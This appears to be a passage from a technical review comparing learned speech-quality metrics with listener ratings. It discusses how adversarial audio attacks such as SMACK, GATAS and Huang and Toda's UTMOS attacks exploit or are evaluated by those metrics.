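Manocha and colleagues trained DPAM, published in 2020, on answers to a different question. Listeners heard two recordings and said whether they were the same or different. DPAM passes both recordings, $a$ and $b$, through one network and adds up the differences in the activity they produce in its layers:

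$$D(a,b) = \sum_l w_l \cdot |F_l(a) - F_l(b)|$$

Here $F_l(a)$ is the activity in layer $l$, and $w_l$ sets how much each part of that layer counts. A small classifier predicts an answer from the distance $D$, and training fits these predictions to the listeners' answers.

Same-or-different answers carry little information once a change is obvious, because nearly everyone says "different" whether the clip has a faint hiss or is ruined. For CDPAM, the 2021 successor, Manocha and colleagues added forced choices, in which listeners said which of two clips was closer to a reference. They also pretrained the network with a contrastive loss, the kind PAMT uses.

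| Measure | What listeners judged | Needs the original |
|---|---|---|
| NISQA | Quality of a clip | No |
| UTMOS | Quality of a synthetic clip | No |
| DPAM | Whether two clips are the same | Yes |
| CDPAM | The same, and which of two clips is closer to a reference | Yes |

NISQA and UTMOS score one recording at a time, so they can't measure how much it differs from another. A calm and an angry reading of the same sentence can both get high quality scores, although any listener would notice the difference. DPAM and CDPAM compare two recordings, but the accuracy of their distances depends on their training, and CDPAM's correlation with listeners' choices in Liu and colleagues' music test was only 0.22.

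### A quality score inside the attack

*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023), one of the rival attacks in the 2024 speech study, is meant to make a speech recogniser transcribe the wrong words or a speaker recogniser name the wrong person. Instead of adding noise, it alters the prosody of the speech, which covers intonation, rhythm and the loudness of individual words.

Their program has a speech generator that takes the original recording, its text and a list of numbers controlling the prosody from moment to moment. The generator keeps the speaker's general tone of voice fixed. A genetic algorithm tries many lists of numbers, keeps the best, and recombines and mutates them. A second stage then refines the best list by trying small random changes and moving in the direction that helps most. Both stages work on the loss

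$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x^*) + w\,Q(x^*)$$

where $x^*$ is the altered clip, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the recogniser's answer is from the one the attacker wants, and $Q$ is the NISQA score. (The program minimises this sum, so a positive $w$ would reward bad quality. The researchers presumably reversed the sign somewhere.)

Yu and colleagues chose NISQA because an angry reading of a sentence can be very far from a neutral one by any norm and still sound human. This is a good reason not to use norms for this attack, but it also means that the quality term doesn't limit how different the new reading sounds from the old one.

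Yu and colleagues then used NISQA to evaluate the results. Attacks on speech recognisers averaged 3.31, and attacks on speaker recognisers averaged 3.37. They consider this close to normal speech, because clean recordings in a collection of acted emotional speech also averaged 3.37. But scores in that collection vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.82, and the attacked recordings came from elsewhere. The unaltered speech in *Whispering Under the Eaves* averaged 3.99. The attack also searched for clips with good NISQA scores, so a good score is weak evidence of speech quality.

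The listening test is better evidence. After excluding people who failed an attention check, Yu and colleagues had 168 listeners. In one part, the listeners typed out what they heard in 12 clips and rated the quality of each from 1 to 5:

| Clips | Word errors in listeners' transcripts | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Four originals | 2.15% | 3.77 |
| Four SMACK clips | 4.68% | 3.58 |
| Four clips from an older, norm-based attack | 18.8% | 1.89 |

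SMACK's clips were almost as good as the originals and far better than the older attack's. With so many listeners, the averages for these 12 clips are precise. But four clips are a very small sample of the 2,500 the researchers attempted in their main experiment, and they don't say how they picked the four.

In the other part, listeners heard a SMACK clip and a recording of the person the speaker recogniser had mistaken it for, and said whether the speakers were the same. They were wrong or unsure 7.82% of the time, so they could usually tell that the SMACK clip was not the target speaker, as intended. They also gave each pair a single quality rating. The average for SMACK was 3.61, but one clip in every pair was an ordinary recording, which probably raised the rating.

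No one in either part of this test was asked to compare a SMACK clip with its original, so the test did not measure how changed the speech sounded. The new listeners in the 2024 speech study did compare them, and rated how similar the speakers sounded at an average of 4.61 out of 7. A SMACK clip could therefore have good quality and still sound clearly different from its original.

### The 2026 ratings of SMACK

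Three years later, SMACK did very badly in another listening test. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) compares it with the paper's own method, GATAS, which finds speech that a recogniser gets wrong. GATAS blends noise into a speech synthesiser's internal description of each phoneme, so the synthesiser pronounces some words slightly differently. The paper also compares GATAS with PGD, which uses the recogniser's gradient to perturb the waveform, and with a search that mixes random noise directly into the waveform.

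Ten people from an academic setting rated ten clips of each kind from 1 to 5. They rated technical quality, which the question described as "noise, distortion, clarity", and semantic quality, meaning whether the spoken content was intelligible and made sense. The UTMOS averages cover 100 sentences for each method:

| Clips | UTMOS | Technical quality | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | | 4.92 | 4.01 |
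| GATAS | 4.47 | 4.81 | 3.86 |
| PGD | 4.44 | 3.73 | 3.98 |
| SMACK | 2.10 | 1.31 | 1.57 |
| Noise mixed into the waveform | 2.11 | 1.24 | 1.33 |

On this evidence, SMACK's clips were hardly better than speech buried in noise. In Yu and colleagues' test they had been only 0.19 points below the originals, and here they were 3.61 points below unaltered speech. But the two tests had little in common:

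| | Yu and colleagues | Wilbrand Peña and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the attack | A chosen wrong transcript | Any wrong transcript |
| Recogniser | Five systems, including DeepSpeech 2 and Google's | Whisper tiny |
| Loss | Wrong answer plus NISQA | Replaced |
| Queries per clip | 1,157 on average | 300 |
| Question | Overall quality | Noise, distortion and clarity |
| SMACK clips rated | 4 | 10 |
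| Listeners | 168 | 10 |

Neither the small panel nor the wording can explain a gap this large, although "noise" and "distortion" direct attention to technical faults. UTMOS, which no wording can influence, also gave the SMACK clips a low score. The clips were very likely bad, and the reason must be how the researchers made them.

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues point out that Yu and colleagues designed SMACK for older recognisers and for a chosen target phrase. They argue that its search is poorly guided without a target. This is possible, but they didn't test this explanation by running the original, targeted version on Whisper.

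Two details of the set-up suggest another explanation. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues replaced SMACK's loss and don't say whether the new one kept the NISQA term. They also let SMACK use all 300 queries, whereas GATAS could stop once a clip met its targets for a wrong transcript and good sound. If the new loss had no term to maintain quality, it rewarded SMACK for moving the transcript away from the right one without limiting it to subtle changes. Garbling the sentence would achieve this, and garbled speech would get a semantic rating of about 1.57.

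The two studies are therefore compatible, because one is evidence that a few of SMACK's original clips sounded good, and the other that an adapted version of SMACK produces clips that sound bad. Researchers could test how representative those few clips were by playing new listeners a random sample of the original clips, each alongside its unaltered recording.

The 2026 table also suggests that UTMOS can miss differences that listeners hear. GATAS and PGD differ by only 0.02 points on UTMOS, but by more than a point in listeners' technical ratings. Neither attack was optimised against UTMOS (GATAS used PESQ, which compares a clip with its original), so the mismatch didn't come from an optimiser exploiting its weaknesses. UTMOS may be bad at detecting faint noise because it was trained on synthetic speech from complete systems. However, the ratings of PGD clips varied widely, and the listening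 test included only ten clips per method.

### Attacking UTMOS on purpose

Huang and Toda tried to make UTMOS fail in two opposite ways. One attack ruins the speech while keeping its UTMOS score high, and the other lowers the score but is designed to keep the speech sounding good.

Both attacks need a measure of the harm to quality at every step, and Huang and Toda used the L2 distance from the original. With $u$ for the UTMOS score and $x_0$ for the original, the two problems are

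$$\min_x\; -\|x-x_0\|_2 + \lambda\,|u(x)-u(x_0)| \qquad \text{(ruin the speech, keep the score)}$$

$$\min_x\; -|u(x)-u(x_0)| + \lambda\,\|x-x_0\|_2 \qquad \text{(lower the score, keep the speech)}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strictly the optimiser must keep the second quantity constant. The L2 distance only guides the search. Huang and Toda evaluated the finished clips with PESQ and had listeners judge some of them.

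They ran each attack in three spaces, meaning three descriptions of the sound that the optimiser could change:

- the waveform itself, where it can move every sample freely
- the mel spectrogram, which the neural network HiFi-GAN turns back into speech
- the internal code of EnCodec, a neural network that compresses speech, music and other audio and then reconstructs it

HiFi-GAN was trained only on speech, so it tends to produce something speech-like from any spectrogram. EnCodec can produce a wider range of sounds, and changing the waveform directly can produce any sound. The runs started from 30 short recordings of different speakers, each with a UTMOS score above 4, and each run took 50 steps.

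As a baseline, Huang and Toda added random noise in each space. PESQ and UTMOS then fell together, as they should.

The attack that ruins the speech worked in all three spaces: it produced clips with low PESQ scores but UTMOS scores close to the original's. In one run in the waveform space, the first step covered the voice in strong white noise, and both scores fell sharply. The optimiser then made tiny adjustments to the noise until UTMOS was high again, while PESQ stayed low. Huang and Toda present these results as graphs. They left the clips out of their listening test because PESQ and their own listening already indicated severe damage, so there are no independent ratings of how bad the clips with high UTMOS scores sound.

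Lowering the score without harming the speech was much harder. Fourteen people rated the quality of ten clips from each of eight groups. Each space appears twice, with a stricter and a looser limit on the change:

| Clips | UTMOS | PESQ | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.50 | 4.46 |
| Random noise | 2.51 | 1.32 | 2.01 |
| Waveform, strict | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| Waveform, loose | 1.50 | 2.35 | 2.69 |
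| Mel spectrogram, strict | 2.16 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
| Mel spectrogram, loose | 1.35 | 2.19 | 1.96 |
| EnCodec, strict | 2.01 | 3.41 | 3.50 |
| EnCodec, loose | 1.36 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Listeners rated every attacked group clearly below the originals, so none of the attacks preserved quality completely. For the strict mel-spectrogram clips, the UTMOS score of 2.16 was close to the listeners' 2.24, so the attack had lowered the score by making the speech worse.

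UTMOS was least accurate on EnCodec. In the strict version, the UTMOS score fell by 2.29 points, while the listeners' rating fell by 0.96. UTMOS also scored these clips half a point lower than speech with random noise, while listeners rated them about a point and a half higher. Across the eight groups, the Spearman correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.60 for UTMOS and 0.98 for PESQ. PESQ had the advantage of comparing each clip with its original, and the attack wasn't aimed at it.

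### Why optimisers find a score's mistakes

A learned score can be written as the true quality of a clip plus an error:

$$s(x) = q(x) + e(x)$$

When researchers score clips that somebody else chose, the model's errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they partly cancel in an average. An optimiser that looks for the highest score $s$ favours clips with high quality or large positive errors. If quality is hard to improve and positive errors are easy to find, the search will mostly find clips whose scores are too high.

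How much the score exaggerates the winning clip's quality depends on the search. Suppose a program picks the highest-scoring of several equally good clips, and the score's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. With 10 clips, the score will overrate the winner by an average of about 1.5 times the typical error. With 1,000 clips, the average will be about 3.2 times, and with the 8,008 instrument mixes in the 2022 grid search, about 3.8 times. The exaggeration grows slowly because each additional clip is another random draw. The 2022 mixes probably also shared most of their errors, which may be why listeners' ratings of the finished hip-hop clips were close to qDev.

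A gradient search doesn't draw at random. Suppose that moving any one of the 80,000 samples in a five-second clip by a barely audible step changes the score by 0.0001, up for some samples and down for others. If the steps have random directions, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically

$$0.0001 \times \sqrt{80{,}000} \approx 0.03$$

The gradient gives the helpful direction for every sample, so all the effects add up:

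$$0.0001 \times 80{,}000 = 8$$

This is more than the full range of the 1-to-5 scale. No real network stays so regular over that distance, but the example shows how a score can give sensible results for random noise and fail completely on noise adjusted by an optimiser, as happened with UTMOS in Huang and Toda's experiments.

The lack of a useful gradient gives qDev some protection, but SMACK's second stage shows that a program can estimate a direction from many trial scores without seeing inside the model. SMACK adjusts only a short list of prosody settings, though, so it has far fewer ways to exploit NISQA than an optimiser that can freely change 80,000 audio samples.

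Huang and Toda limited the search to sounds that a speech generator can produce, but the attack could still ruin the speech while its UTMOS score held steady. It succeeded through both HiFi-GAN and EnCodec. Using a generator did make the search smoother, with quality declining gradually.

Huang and Toda conclude that UTMOS may be particularly unreliable as a target for optimisation, but can still be used with caution on finished speech. This also matters for speech synthesis, because developers train synthesisers to score well on such models. Researchers who use one score to search for adversarial audio shouldn't judge the result by that score alone. A second neural network isn't ideal for checking the result either, as it may have similar weaknesses, so Huang and Toda chose the older PESQ algorithm and checked it with the listening test.

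### Predicted quality next to human ratings

*Whispering Under the Eaves* reports NISQA scores and listeners' ratings for the same methods, so readers can see how large NISQA's errors are. Its system, AudioShield, protects phone calls from automatic transcription. AudioShield passes the caller's voice through an autoencoder, a network that encodes speech and then reconstructs it, and adds a single prepared perturbation to the encoded version. The researchers dropped SNR as a measure because they don't add noise to the recording itself.

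One test compared AudioShield with three methods that add a fixed perturbation directly to the waveform, one by Neekhara and colleagues, one by Zong and colleagues, and one called AdvDDoS. NISQA scored 2,000 clips per method, and 49 people rated the quality of five clips per method. In a second, live test, a loudspeaker played ten recordings to a laptop's microphone, and the laptop altered the speech as it arrived.

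| Method | NISQA | Listeners | NISQA, live | Listeners, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioShield | 2.45 | 2.91 | 3.54 | 3.12 |
| Neekhara | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.37 | 1.95 |
| AdvDDoS | 1.54 | 1.44 | 1.07 | 1.80 |
| Zong | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

In the main test, NISQA ranked the methods in the same order as the listeners did. In the live test, it again put AudioShield far ahead but put AdvDDoS last, whereas listeners rated AdvDDoS half a point above Zong's method. NISQA's scores differed from the listeners' by up to 0.73 points. For AudioShield, they were nearly half a point too low in the main test and nearly half a point too high in the live test, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove the error.

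These figures support using NISQA to tell a fairly good method from three very noisy ones. They give less reason to trust it when two methods differ by half a point, as competing attacks often do. The listeners rated quality and didn't compare the clips with the originals, so 2.91 doesn't measure how much AudioShield changed a caller's voice.

AudioShield also did little to optimise for NISQA. It used NISQA when choosing among four autoencoders, where the winner scored 3.84 and the others between 2.15 and 3.33, but left it out of the loss that shaped the perturbation. NISQA might stop agreeing with listeners if an optimiser followed its gradient for thousands of steps.
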